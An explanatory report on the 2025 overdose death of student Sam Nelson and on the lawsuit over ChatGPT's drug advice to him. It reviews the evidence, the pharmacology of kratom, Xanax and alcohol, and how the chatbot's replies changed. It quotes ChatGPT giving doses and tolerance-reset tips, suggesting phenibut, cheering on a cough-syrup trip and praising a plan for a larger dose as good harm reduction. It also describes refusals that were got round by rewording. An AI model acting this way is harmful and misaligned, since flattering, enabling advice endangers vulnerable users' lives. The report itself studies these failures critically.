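# The death of Sam Nelson and ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs

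## Who Sam Nelson was and what is known about his death

Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, who died in San Jose, California, on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom. Xanax is a brand name of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine that doctors prescribe for anxiety. Kratom is a plant product sold in American smoke shops and gas stations, and its main compounds act partly on the body's opioid receptors. Hours before he died, Nelson asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about taking Xanax on top of kratom. He had been asking it about drugs for about eighteen months. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, read the conversations after his death and took them to the news site SFGATE, which reported on them in January 2026. In May 2026 she and her husband Angus Scott, Nelson's stepfather, sued OpenAI.

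People have since argued about how much ChatGPT's answers contributed to Nelson's death and how a chatbot should respond to someone who intends to take drugs anyway.

### His life and his use of ChatGPT

Citing the lawsuit, PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports that Nelson majored in psychology, minored in writing and had a cat named Simba. His mother remembers him as empathetic, funny and close to his family, according to the same account. He had friends and good grades. In ABC15's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*, Angus Scott said that such a death could happen to anybody, including "honor roll kids". Nelson also lived with anxiety and depression.

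Nelson began using ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, while he was in high school, for homework, career questions and general curiosity. He also used it to sort out computer problems, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Futurism's *Trip Sitter* reports that he later wrote to it about his personal relationships, and it became something like a confidant. His parents knew he used it for schoolwork and saw no harm in that, because they thought ChatGPT was an advanced search engine. Nelson once told his mother that it "had to be right" because it had access to "everything on the internet".

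The complaint that opened his parents' lawsuit includes graphs of how many messages he sent ChatGPT. The number rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before his death, or more than forty-five a day. The parents' side prepared the count, which covers every subject he raised, not only drugs. Still, homework is unlikely to explain an increase that large.

The earliest drug question that reporters have dated was "How many grams of kratom gets you a strong high?" ChatGPT declined to answer. Virdi's *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice* dates the log to 19 November 2023. Nelson was 18 at the time, so he was legally an adult throughout the drug conversations.

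The main dates run as follows.

- Spring 2023: Nelson started using ChatGPT. The oldest screenshot in the complaint, from 25 April, has him asking about the news.
- 19 November 2023: he asked about kratom and got a refusal.
- 13 May 2024: OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that the parents say he was using from then on.
- 30 May 2025: he had told his mother about his drug use, and he visited a clinic for help.
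- 31 May 2025: he had his last exchange with ChatGPT at around 3 am and died that day.
- 5 January 2026: SFGATE published its report, based on chat logs from his mother.
- February 2026: OpenAI retired GPT-4o.
- 12 May 2026: the parents filed their lawsuit in San Francisco.
- September 2026: the press reported Turner-Scott's testimony to the US Congress.

### What his mother found

Turner-Scott learned of her son's drug problem shortly before he died, and of ChatGPT's role in it only afterwards. She found him unresponsive in his San Jose bedroom the day after the clinic visit, according to Hoodline's *San Jose Mom Says ChatGPT Egged On Drug Binge* (2026). That local story carries an "AI Assisted" label, which is a reason for some caution. The complaint describes the same scene and adds that it was afternoon, he was in bed, and his lips were blue.

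Nelson's mother told the New York Times that she at first blamed the drugs, according to its report, republished by The Star as *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). Then she found the detailed advice in his ChatGPT history. "This robot is becoming his drug buddy," she told the newspaper, adding that she wondered as she read whether it was real. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, she said she knew he used ChatGPT for homework but had no idea about his other uses of it, or that it could discuss drug use at all.

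Turner-Scott went to SFGATE hoping to warn people against relying on chatbots for medical information and to alert OpenAI that its protections were failing. She sued later, with some reluctance. A lawyer herself, she told the New York Times that in many lawsuits only the lawyers win. Meetali Jain, who runs the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, contacted her after the SFGATE story and argued that publicity had not made OpenAI change course but a lawsuit could.

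Turner-Scott acknowledges that her son sought out this information. *Incident 1370* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, an online register of harms involving AI, summarizes her account to SFGATE that the logs contained repeated requests over about eighteen months, and that ChatGPT sometimes gave detailed instructions after initially refusing. Her complaint against OpenAI is that he believed what he read. "Sam trusted ChatGPT," she said in a statement that her lawyers published in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, where she also called him a "smart, happy, normal kid". His remark that ChatGPT "had to be right" supports her complaint, but the public knows of it only through her.

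### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model generates ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI replaces that model every so often without renaming the product. Nelson first asked ChatGPT about kratom six months before GPT-4o existed, so an older model must have produced that refusal.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that engineers have trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. To write a reply, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of sample replies, shifts the probabilities towards answers that people prefer.

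This process does not by itself look anything up in a store of checked facts, although some versions of ChatGPT can also search the web. A wrong statement about a drug can be as fluent as a right one. Chance also affects which words are picked, so the same question may get a cautious answer one day and an obliging one the next. Nelson was partly right about "everything on the internet", because much of the training text comes from there, but that does not guarantee that the replies are correct.

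The "text so far" includes the earlier messages in the conversation, the newest question, and instructions from OpenAI that the user normally does not see. The model can take into account only a limited amount of this text, and this limit is called its context window. When a conversation exceeds this limit, some of the text is left out, usually the oldest messages. A warning that has been left out no longer directly affects the replies.

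ChatGPT's saved memory feature keeps short notes about the user and adds them to later conversations, which would ordinarily start without any information from earlier ones. One note about Nelson recorded "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem", according to Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death*. PPC Land's timeline dates a note of this kind to 3 June 2024, almost a year before he died.

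A safeguard is any rule, training or filter meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. A rule might be a line in the chatbot's hidden instructions, training can make a model more likely to decline certain requests, and a filter is separate software that checks messages as they go in or out. A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines to answer, such as one Nelson received: "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information or guidance on substance abuse." When a refusal comes from training, the model generates it fragment by fragment, like any other reply. The refusal is a likely response to a certain kind of request, but a different wording or conversation can make it less likely.

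### What each kind of evidence can prove

The chat logs are the best evidence in the case, but the public has seen only excerpts. Virdi writes that reporters reviewed eighteen months of conversations, while Hoodline mentions screenshots that Turner-Scott shared, so it is unclear how complete SFGATE's record was. The logs record what Nelson typed, what ChatGPT replied and when, but they cannot establish what he swallowed, whether he reported his doses truthfully, or what he had read on other websites or heard from friends. They also don't normally include OpenAI's hidden instructions to ChatGPT.

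The few dozen excerpts are also a selection from the thousands of messages Nelson exchanged with ChatGPT. They can prove that ChatGPT gave particular replies, but they are weak evidence of how often it warned him, refused him or changed the subject in the other messages.

SFGATE reported that the toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom in his body. According to Gizmodo, the mixture likely stopped his breathing. His family's lawyers describe the overdose as accidental. Toxicology cannot show whether he took the Xanax because of a reply from ChatGPT or would have taken it regardless. All accounts of the sequence of events that night depend on the logs.

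The complaint is 57 pages long and reproduces screenshots from April 2023 up to the morning of Nelson's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported that it was filed in the Superior Court for the County of San Francisco. The screenshots are good evidence of their wording, because OpenAI can check them against its own records and object to any errors. But the parents' lawyers chose them to support a claim. The rest of the complaint, including its account of why ChatGPT answered as it did and what OpenAI's executives knew, consists of allegations that the parents have not yet proved.

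OpenAI has said little about the death, which it called "heartbreaking." It said Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has kept strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI also told Scripps News, whose interview ABC15 carried, that ChatGPT had at first refused. In the broadcaster's paraphrase, further prompts "ultimately did result in such" guidance. If that paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT eventually gave Nelson information about drugs, but it concedes nothing about what caused his death. Its statements about current safeguards have no bearing on what happened in May 2025. Because GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT, outsiders cannot test Nelson's questions on it there.

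### Where the accounts differ

Press reports disagree about Nelson's year of study. Engadget calls him a junior (third-year student) and Gizmodo a sophomore (second-year). PPC Land says he had just finished his freshman year, and CBS News agrees that he "would have been a rising college sophomore". This last version is the most likely, because it fits SFGATE's reporting, repeated by WHMI, that in November 2023 he was 18 and still preparing for college. The New York Times, however, says he was already at Merced in 2023. If SFGATE is right, he was probably still in high school when he first asked about kratom.

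Sources also differ on the date of the first drug question. PPC Land, following the complaint, dates it to January 2024, two months after the kratom log. The dates may refer to different things, since the January questions were about combining substances and the November one was about kratom alone. Gizmodo reports that Turner-Scott found her son the day after his last exchange with ChatGPT, but according to the complaint and the New York Times, she found him later the same day. CBS News calls the parents "a Texas couple", perhaps because they moved after his death. PPC Land also gives his last kratom dose in milligrams and the New York Times in grams, a thousandfold difference. Grams is almost certainly correct, and is the unit Nelson used in his first question.

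Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT warned Nelson that the combination could be dangerous. ABC15 summarised the lawsuit as alleging that it did not. Turner-Scott testified before Congress that ChatGPT had assured him the combination was safe, according to a report in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Yet Gizmodo, working from the same complaint, reported that ChatGPT did warn him about mixing benzodiazepines with sedatives or opioids, and the New York Times quotes a reply that began "Be careful". Engadget quotes narrower wording from the complaint, that ChatGPT "did not tell Sam that this recommended combination would likely kill him". The warnings in the logs are compatible with that wording but contradict ABC15's summary and Turner-Scott's reported testimony.

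## How kratom, Xanax and alcohol together can stop breathing

All three drugs in Nelson's body were depressants, which slow the central nervous system, including the drive to breathe. ChatGPT warned him about mixing them, and the pharmacology supports that warning.

### How each drug slows breathing

People keep breathing in their sleep because nerve cells in the brainstem, at the base of the brain, fire in a steady rhythm that drives the breathing muscles. Other cells detect carbon dioxide, which builds up in the blood when someone breathes too little. A rise in carbon dioxide normally makes the person breathe harder and, if that is not enough, wakes them.

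Kratom affects this system through opioid receptors, the proteins on nerve cells through which morphine also works. When an opioid binds to the mu type of receptor, the cell fires less readily. Breathing slows, and the brainstem reacts less to carbon dioxide. Mitragynine, the most abundant active compound in kratom leaf, is a partial agonist at this receptor, which means it activates the receptor less fully than a drug such as fentanyl does.

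The liver turns some mitragynine into 7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH, which is much stronger. In *Is kratom contributing to deaths in polypharmacy cases?*, Matischak and Burgoon (2026) report that 7-OH binds to the mu receptor about 46 times as strongly as mitragynine and is 13 times as potent a painkiller as morphine in animals. Kratom leaf contains only traces of 7-OH, but since about 2023 American shops have also sold concentrated 7-OH as tablets, gummies and drinks.

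Animal experiments have given different results on how much mitragynine itself slows breathing. In *The respiratory depressant effects of mitragynine are limited by its conversion*, morphine and 7-OH slowed the breathing of mice more as the dose rose, but the effect of mitragynine levelled off, perhaps because the body can convert it to 7-OH only so fast. *Respiratory effects of oral mitragynine and oxycodone in a rodent model* reports that mitragynine did not slow breathing, even at doses far above those people usually take, while the prescription opioid oxycodone did. Both results suggest that mitragynine is less dangerous to breathing than a standard opioid, at least in healthy animals given no other drug.

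Alprazolam, the drug in Xanax, and alcohol work mainly at a different receptor, called GABA-A. GABA is the main chemical the brain uses to quieten nerve cells. When GABA binds to the receptor, a channel opens and lets chloride ions into the cell, which makes the cell less likely to fire. Alprazolam attaches to a separate spot on the receptor and makes the channel open more often, but only when GABA is there too. This limits how far the drug can suppress the brain, which helps explain why an overdose of a benzodiazepine alone seldom kills.

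Alcohol also strengthens the effect of GABA, and it weakens glutamate, the brain's main stimulating chemical. Alcohol's effect has no comparable limit, and enough alcohol alone can stop a person's breathing.

### Why the combination is more dangerous

The brainstem's reaction to carbon dioxide and the ability to wake up both protect a sleeping person from breathing too little. An opioid weakens the brainstem's reaction, while alprazolam and alcohol make the person less likely to wake. Sedation also relaxes the muscles that hold the throat open. Because each drug weakens a protection against the others, their combined effect can be greater than the sum of their separate effects, and amounts that someone has survived separately can be fatal together.

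Breathing usually fails gradually. It becomes slow and shallow, carbon dioxide builds up and makes the person drowsier, and oxygen falls until the heart stops. Vomiting is also a risk, because a heavily sedated person may not cough to clear the airway.

In SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said he would never recommend that someone using kratom take any dose of another depressant such as Xanax. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view of opioid medicines. In 2016 it required opioid painkillers and benzodiazepines to carry boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, that taking the two together can cause extreme sleepiness, slowed breathing, coma and death.

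Kratom does not carry the opioid warning that Xanax does, because it is not an approved medicine. Matischak and Burgoon point out that no rule requires a kratom label to say that the product acts like an opioid. Someone could read the Xanax leaflet carefully and still not realise that its opioid warning was relevant to kratom.

### Whether kratom slows the breakdown of Xanax

Kratom may also raise the amount of another drug in the blood. CYP3A enzymes in the liver and intestinal wall break down alprazolam and many other medicines, and mitragynine inhibits these enzymes in the test tube. Tanna, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also happens in people in *Clinical Assessment of the Drug Interaction Potential of the Psychotropic Natural Product*.

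Researchers gave 12 healthy adults a small dose of midazolam, a benzodiazepine that the enzyme CYP3A breaks down. At least a week later, the same people drank tea made with 2 grams of kratom and took midazolam again 15 minutes afterwards. With kratom, their total exposure to midazolam was 39% higher and its peak level in their blood was 50% higher. The volunteers also took dextromethorphan, a cough medicine that a different enzyme, CYP2D6, breaks down. Kratom did not change its level, even though the mitragynine in kratom strongly inhibits CYP2D6 in the test tube.

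Midazolam did not stay in the blood noticeably longer than usual, so Tanna and colleagues concluded that kratom had acted mainly in the intestine, where it let more of the dose through. Most of a swallowed dose of alprazolam (Xanax) gets through the intestine anyway, so a small amount of kratom should raise alprazolam levels less than it raised midazolam levels.

Nelson, however, told ChatGPT that he had taken 15 grams of kratom, more than seven times the amount in the tea. Larger or repeated doses could inhibit the enzymes in the liver as well, according to Tanna and colleagues, but nobody knows by how much. *Human Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine Pharmacokinetics after Single and Multiple Daily Doses* (Huestis, Brett and colleagues, 2024) reports what it describes as the largest placebo-controlled trial of its kind, in which the highest dose was 4 grams of leaf powder. Even if kratom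 slowed the breakdown of Nelson's Xanax, the drugs' direct effects on his brain probably mattered more. The level of alprazolam in the blood normally takes about eleven hours to fall by half, so slower removal would have made little difference in the first few hours after a single dose.

### What the toxicology report found

The toxicology report on the three drugs came a couple of weeks after Nelson's death. According to SFGATE, the drugs likely depressed his central nervous system and caused asphyxiation, or death from lack of oxygen.

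Nelson's blood alcohol content was 0.125%, more than one and a half times the 0.08% legal limit for adult drivers in almost every US state. Most people are clearly drunk at that level, but deaths from alcohol alone usually involve 0.3% or more. His level may have been higher earlier in the night, because the body keeps clearing alcohol until death.

Press accounts do not give his blood levels of alprazolam or any kratom compound, or establish how much Xanax he took. The alprazolam level could help indicate whether he kept to the small amount ChatGPT had mentioned or took much more.

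A mitragynine level would be harder to interpret, because scientists have not established what level is lethal. *The acute adverse health effects of kratom*, a review of case reports, covers 35 deaths in which the mitragynine concentration in blood from the thigh ranged from 3.5 to 3,600 nanograms per millilitre. Tolerance is one likely reason for this wide range, since regular users can withstand amounts that would be dangerous to other people.

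Nelson may also have used 7-OH. SFGATE reports that he began his last conversation with ChatGPT by asking about "7-OH Consumption and Dosing". If he had taken a concentrated product, the opioid part of the mixture would have been much stronger than with leaf kratom, and the reassuring animal results for mitragynine would not apply. Matischak and Burgoon describe a 29-year-old whose heart and breathing stopped after taking concentrated 7-OH while drunk. The patient needed ten minutes of resuscitation but recovered promptly after two doses of naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. This quick recovery is strong evidence that 7-OH caused the collapse by acting on those receptors.

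The 15 grams that Nelson reported suggests he took ordinary kratom, because people measure leaf powder in grams and concentrated 7-OH in milligrams, but he could have taken both. A positive test for mitragynine would not show which he took, since 7-OH products can also cause one. The laboratory would have had to test specifically for 7-OH, and soon. Matischak and Burgoon cite a study in which the compound was stable for only seven days in refrigerated blood and had fallen by more than half after sixty. Press accounts do not say whether anyone ran that test.

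### Other deaths involving kratom

Most people who die with kratom in their bodies have taken something else too. Towers, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Increases in Kratom-Related Reports to Poison Centers*, found that US poison centres received 258 reports about kratom in 2015 and 3,434 in 2025. The reports for those eleven years include 233 deaths, and 184 of them (79%) involved more than one substance. Opioids were involved in 62% of the deaths, benzodiazepines in 20% and alcohol in 19%. Reporting is voluntary. The data also do not distinguish leaf kratom from concentrated 7-OH, so it is unclear how much the newer 7-OH products contributed to a sharp rise in 2025.

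Florida's medical examiners test for drugs more systematically, though not identically in every case. *Association of postmortem mitragynine positivity with fatal drug toxicity in polysubstance exposures* (Suriaga, Tappen and colleagues, 2026) covers 61,234 deaths there from 2020 to 2023 in which toxicology had found at least one substance. Mitragynine was present in 1,133 of them, and 93% of those people also had other drugs in their bodies. Opioids were present in 76%, benzodiazepines in 29% and alcohol in 26%. The records showed mitragynine alone in only 80 cases, and the examiners attributed 43 of those deaths to mitragynine toxicity.

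Suriaga and colleagues found that mitragynine was associated with about four times the odds of a death from drug toxicity, after adjusting for other drugs, age, illness and the manner of death. This does not prove that kratom caused the extra deaths, because the data included no concentrations and people who use kratom may differ from others in ways that the records do not capture. Alcohol does not protect people from overdoses, but the same analysis linked it to lower odds of a drug death, probably because many of the drinkers died in other ways, such as in car crashes. Odds ratios from this kind of data are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a particular mixture is.

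Nelson's death fits the general pattern of kratom deaths in that he had taken several drugs together, but most of those cases also involved another opioid, often fentanyl or heroin. Press accounts of his toxicology mention neither, and kratom, or 7-OH, seems to have been the only opioid-like drug in his body. Xanax and alcohol can be fatal together even without kratom, so it is impossible to tell from the available evidence how much the kratom contributed.

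### The legal status of kratom and 7-OH

Neither kratom nor 7-OH was a federally controlled substance when Nelson died. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had announced in 2016 that it would ban mitragynine and 7-OH, but it withdrew the plan after a public outcry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*, the FDA does not accept 7-OH as a lawful medicine, dietary supplement or food additive. The FDA has sent warning letters to sellers and seized products. It also regards kratom in food and supplements as unlawful, but shops still sold both kratom and 7-OH.

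The federal government moved to restrict concentrated products in 2026. On 1 July, DEA gave notice that it would temporarily place 7-OH above a certain threshold in Schedule I, the strictest category, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. DEA's August order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), put three related compounds in Schedule I before 7-OH.

The order on 7-OH itself followed on 4 December and takes effect on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026). It lasts two years, with a possible one-year extension. It covers solid products with more than 1 milligram of 7-OH per gram, and products with less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH. It would not cover the powder that Tanna and colleagues used in their tea, which had less than an eighth of a milligram of 7-OH per gram and more than 150 times as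 much mitragynine as 7-OH.

The new federal ban does not cover products made from the kratom plant, according to Associated Press' *Trump officials issue a ban on synthetic kratom* (2026), although some states prohibit them. If Nelson took only leaf kratom, the ban would not have stopped shops from selling it.

### Signs of an overdose and what to do

Someone whose breathing is failing can look deeply asleep. They may not respond to shouting or to a firm rub on the breastbone. Their breathing may be slow, shallow or irregular, often with heavy snoring or gurgling. Their lips and fingernails may turn blue or grey, and their skin may feel cold and clammy. Very small pupils suggest an opioid, but normal pupils do not rule one out.

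Some people have milder symptoms first. Two weeks before he died, Nelson told ChatGPT that his vision was blurry after apparently mixing kratom and Xanax. Smolin told SFGATE that this could have been a sign that his nervous system was beginning to shut down.

US health agencies advise people to call 911 immediately if someone will not wake up or is having trouble breathing, and to give naloxone if they have it. Pharmacies sell it as a nasal spray without a prescription. Naloxone can reverse the effects of kratom and 7-OH on opioid receptors, but it does not counteract alprazolam or alcohol, so the person may remain unconscious and still needs an ambulance. It is very unlikely to harm someone who has not taken an opioid, so the agencies recommend it even when nobody knows what the person took.

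The emergency dispatcher can talk the caller through rescue breaths or chest compressions. A person who is breathing should lie on their side so that vomit does not block the airway. Someone should stay with them rather than leave them to "sleep it off", because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does. For a person who is awake and has no serious symptoms, US poison centres give free, confidential advice at any hour on 1-800-222-1222.

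## How ChatGPT's answers about drugs changed over eighteen months

Between November 2023 and May 2025, ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer Nelson's drug questions, sometimes warned him but gave practical detail anyway, and sometimes encouraged him. The refusals that the public has seen came early and the clearest encouragement seems to have come late, but ChatGPT was still warning him on his last night.

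Press reports and the complaint give dates for roughly ten exchanges about drugs before that night, which is very few for someone who eventually sent about 1,400 messages a month. Four of them are from May 2025.

### The early refusals

On 19 November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom gives a strong high, explaining that he wanted to avoid an overdose and that there wasn't much information online. Virdi reports in *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* that ChatGPT said it could not provide "information or guidance on using substances" and directed him to a healthcare professional. Nelson replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the browser tab.

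A doctor could have warned him that kratom is much more dangerous with alcohol or Xanax, but the refusal, as reported, did not include this warning. Nobody has established how much kratom is lethal, so a doctor could not have given him a reliable limit either.

In the public record, more than a year separates ChatGPT's refusal from its first dated reply with practical detail. OpenAI's statement, as reported by Scripps News, described a refusal and then further prompts, which could be read as a few minutes of persistence.

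According to the complaint, Nelson began asking ChatGPT in January 2024 how to combine substances safely, including prescription pills, alcohol and nicotine. PPC Land (2026) reports that he often used phrases such as "will I be ok if" or "is it safe to consume". These are yes-or-no questions, but the risk depends on the amounts, the person's tolerance and what else they have taken.

In a screenshot from 9 April 2024, ChatGPT was still refusing to answer questions about recreational drugs. Engadget, describing the early refusals in the complaint, reports that ChatGPT also warned Nelson in general terms that taking drugs can have serious consequences for his health and well-being.

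Turner-Scott told CBS News that ChatGPT can end a conversation if OpenAI programs it to, and that the company "took away the programming that did that". In November 2023, ChatGPT declined to answer Nelson's question but did not end the conversation. Nelson left it himself and could have asked again.

### Practical answers by December 2024

The next dated exchange came nearly eight months after the April refusal. OpenAI released GPT-4o during that gap, and the parents blame the new model and its instructions for the change in ChatGPT's answers. The published excerpts do not show whether the answers changed immediately or gradually. Nelson was still discussing drugs in the meantime. ChatGPT saved its note about his substance abuse in early June 2024 and, according to PPC Land, added his interest in drug use later that month.

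On 1 December 2024, ChatGPT gave Nelson the "pros" and "cons" of using one drug to come down from another, under bold subheadings. The cons gave some warning, but the layout presented a dangerous practice as an ordinary choice. PPC Land does not name the drugs. People who do this often take a depressant as a stimulant wears off. The depressant can then affect them more strongly than they expect, because the stimulant no longer masks it.

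Eight days later, Nelson asked what amounts of Xanax and alcohol could kill a man with some tolerance to both. He demanded "actual numerical answers" and told ChatGPT not to dodge the question. Virdi gives this as an example of how Nelson got around OpenAI's rules by making his questions hypothetical, but quotes only Nelson's side of the exchange. Nelson's wording suggests he was used to evasive answers, so ChatGPT was probably still withholding some information in December 2024.

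Nelson may have asked about the limit in order to stay below it, which would fit his repeated statements that he did not want to overdose. But someone considering suicide could ask the same question, and ChatGPT could judge his intent only from what he wrote. Any number would also have been unreliable, because tolerance varies widely and the two drugs strengthen each other's effects. A careful person would have asked why he wanted to know before discussing amounts.

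### Xanax and cannabis in February 2025

In February 2025, Nelson told ChatGPT that anxiety normally kept him from smoking cannabis, and asked whether it was safe to combine it with a large amount of Xanax. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was unsafe. When he asked again, describing the amount of Xanax in milder terms, ChatGPT advised him on how to do it instead of repeating the warning. WHMI, which carried a Fox News version of the story, dates this exchange to February 2023, but Nelson did not start using ChatGPT until that spring.

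Nelson had just described the dose as high when he asked about a smaller one. ChatGPT could not check which he was going to take, and it answered the question about the smaller dose. A smaller dose carries less risk, so it is reasonable to answer differently, but a pharmacist who heard both versions would probably have asked him which was true.

A doctor might also have paid more attention to the reason Nelson gave, which was that he wanted to take a sedative so he could keep using cannabis even though it made him anxious.

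### Kratom tolerance and Xanax in May 2025

By May 2025, Nelson was asking how to manage the effects of regular use. On 2 May, ChatGPT offered him two "tolerance reset" programmes for kratom, "Taper (Safest)" and "Short Break (Painful but fast)". Engadget describes what may be the same exchange, in which ChatGPT told him that with his high tolerance, even a large amount of kratom would feel muted on a full stomach, and then advised him to taper.

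Doctors also use tapering, or gradually reducing a drug, to help people who depend on opioids. However, the term "tolerance reset" suggests that the aim was to make kratom work better afterwards, rather than to help him stop taking it. That is risky because someone whose tolerance has fallen can overdose on an amount they used to tolerate.

ChatGPT also recommended other substances to ease the withdrawal, including phenibut, a depressant that the FDA has not approved. Phenibut can cause addiction after as few as three days, according to PPC Land's account of the complaint. Nelson was already asking about Xanax and alcohol, so phenibut was another depressant he might combine with them.

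On 13 May, ChatGPT described how a Xanax high would unfold, adjusting the description for Nelson's weight and the tolerance he had reported. Its only information about him was what he had typed, although these personal details could make the reply look like a medical assessment.

### The emergency of 17 May 2025

Four days later, a friend of Nelson's messaged ChatGPT about a possible "Xanax overdose emergency". The friend wrote that Nelson had taken 185 Xanax tablets the night before and was struggling to type for himself. ChatGPT replied, "You are in a life-threatening medical emergency," and called the dose "astronomically fatal", according to Wilkins in *ChatGPT Gave Teen Advice to Get Higher on Drugs Until He Died*.

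This was the right response, whether or not the number was accurate. The figure of 185 comes from the friend's message, and press accounts do not confirm it. An overdose of a benzodiazepine alone seldom kills, but nobody could assume that Nelson had taken only Xanax. Wilkins reports that mixing Xanax with kratom had caused his condition.

Over about ten hours of conversation, ChatGPT gradually moved away from its first answer. It mixed medical advice with tips on reducing Nelson's tolerance so that one Xanax would "f**k you up", and it advised him about nausea. Nelson also asked it to leave out the dangers. Because the conversation had begun with a reported overdose, the dangers were the most important part of the answer, and a request that would often be a harmless way to get a shorter answer was itself a reason for concern.

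Nelson also mentioned blurry vision, which the toxicologist Craig Smollin considered a possible sign that his nervous system was shutting down. Smollin had not examined him, and Xanax can blur a person's vision even when it is not about to stop their breathing. But nobody could have ruled out the more serious explanation from text alone. A nurse at a poison centre would have wanted to know how Nelson was breathing and whether someone was with him, and might well have sent him to hospital.

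Some softening of the first warning would have been understandable, because a person who is still asking questions many hours after an overdose may have survived the most dangerous period. The advice on tolerance is much harder to justify. Its stated aim was a stronger effect from each tablet, and although it might have led him to take fewer tablets, a lower tolerance would have made another large dose more dangerous.

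Nelson survived, but he died two weeks later.

### Encouragement to take cough syrup

ChatGPT's answers were most enthusiastic when Nelson asked about cough syrup. He discussed Robitussin and Delsym, two brands sold in versions that contain dextromethorphan, or DXM. Large amounts of DXM can cause hallucinations, a feeling of detachment from the body, confusion, a racing heart and seizures. Some cough syrups also contain other medicines that are toxic in large quantities.

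Nelson wrote that he wanted to go "full trippy peaking hard" and asked for help. "Hell yes," ChatGPT replied, "let's go full trippy mode." It told him he was in "the perfect window for peaking", offered to help him adjust his surroundings and state of mind for the strongest effect, and suggested personalised playlists. WHMI attributes the "Hell yes" line to Nelson, but Wilkins and Virdi attribute it to ChatGPT, and it makes sense only as an answer to his request.

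Wilkins reports that ChatGPT also gave Nelson specific amounts of Robitussin based on how intense an experience he wanted. This made the strength of the high the goal, although the risks rise with it.

During another trip, which lasted nearly ten hours, Nelson told ChatGPT he would use it as his trip sitter because he had "gotten stuck in a loop of asking you things". A trip sitter is a sober companion who watches over someone who has taken a drug. A human sitter can notice confusion or trouble breathing and call an ambulance, but ChatGPT could respond only to what Nelson typed.

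Nelson told ChatGPT that he was thinking of taking much more next time. Based on what he had told it over the previous nine hours, ChatGPT called this "a really solid and smart takeaway" and praised his "good harm reduction instincts". Harm reduction is a public health approach that tries to make drug use less dangerous without first requiring people to stop. ChatGPT later called the idea "a rational and focused plan for your next trip".

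The praise had some basis. ChatGPT's summary specified cough syrup "alone", so Nelson apparently planned not to mix it with anything else, which reduces the risk. But he also planned to take a larger amount, which increases the risk, and ChatGPT approved the whole plan in terms of safety. Nelson had said in his first reported drug question that he was afraid of overdosing, and he could easily have taken the phrase "harm reduction" as reassurance.

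The date of this conversation is uncertain. Wilkins describes it before the events of May 2025, but in PPC Land's timeline of the complaint, ChatGPT recommended the same amount of cough syrup on 26 May, based on Nelson's weight. If both accounts refer to the same conversation, which seems likely, ChatGPT praised the plan nine days after the overdose emergency and five days before he died.

### Warnings continued alongside the advice

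Nelson's parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became a "validator of harmful behaviors", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). The cough syrup conversations are strong evidence for that description, but the cannabis exchange is weaker because ChatGPT first told Nelson the combination was unsafe and complied only when he asked again.

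Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* quotes the complaint's further allegation that ChatGPT began "pushing increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs". In most of the published exchanges, Nelson chose the drug and ChatGPT helped him use it, so "pushing" is too strong a word for much of the record, although ChatGPT did add suggestions of its own, such as the phenibut and the playlists. Its approval may also have made him more willing to go ahead, but the logs cannot prove that.

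ChatGPT also continued to warn him. The complaint includes a reply, which Engadget does not date, about the dangers of taking cocaine, alcohol and diphenhydramine (a sedating allergy medicine often sold as Benadryl) in quick succession. On 17 May 2025, ChatGPT immediately recognised the reported overdose as an emergency, and on the night of 31 May it cautioned him against taking Xanax with alcohol.

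When ChatGPT refused Nelson's requests in 2023 and early 2024, it did not go on to help him take the drug. The main change was that in many later exchanges, it warned him of the danger and then gave amounts, timings or remedies, sometimes in the same reply. Someone who already intends to take a drug may take such an answer to mean that the advice makes it safe enough.

None of the excerpts dated after April 2024 shows ChatGPT refusing without also giving advice. It may still have simply refused in other exchanges, which reporters and the parents' lawyers had less reason to publish.

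## The last conversation, message by message

At 12:21 a.m. on Saturday 31 May 2025, Nelson asked ChatGPT whether a little Xanax would relieve nausea from kratom. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and then suggested an amount to take. His parents' lawyers and the press have given conflicting accounts of that reply, but the published excerpts resolve most of the differences.

### The evening and the first messages

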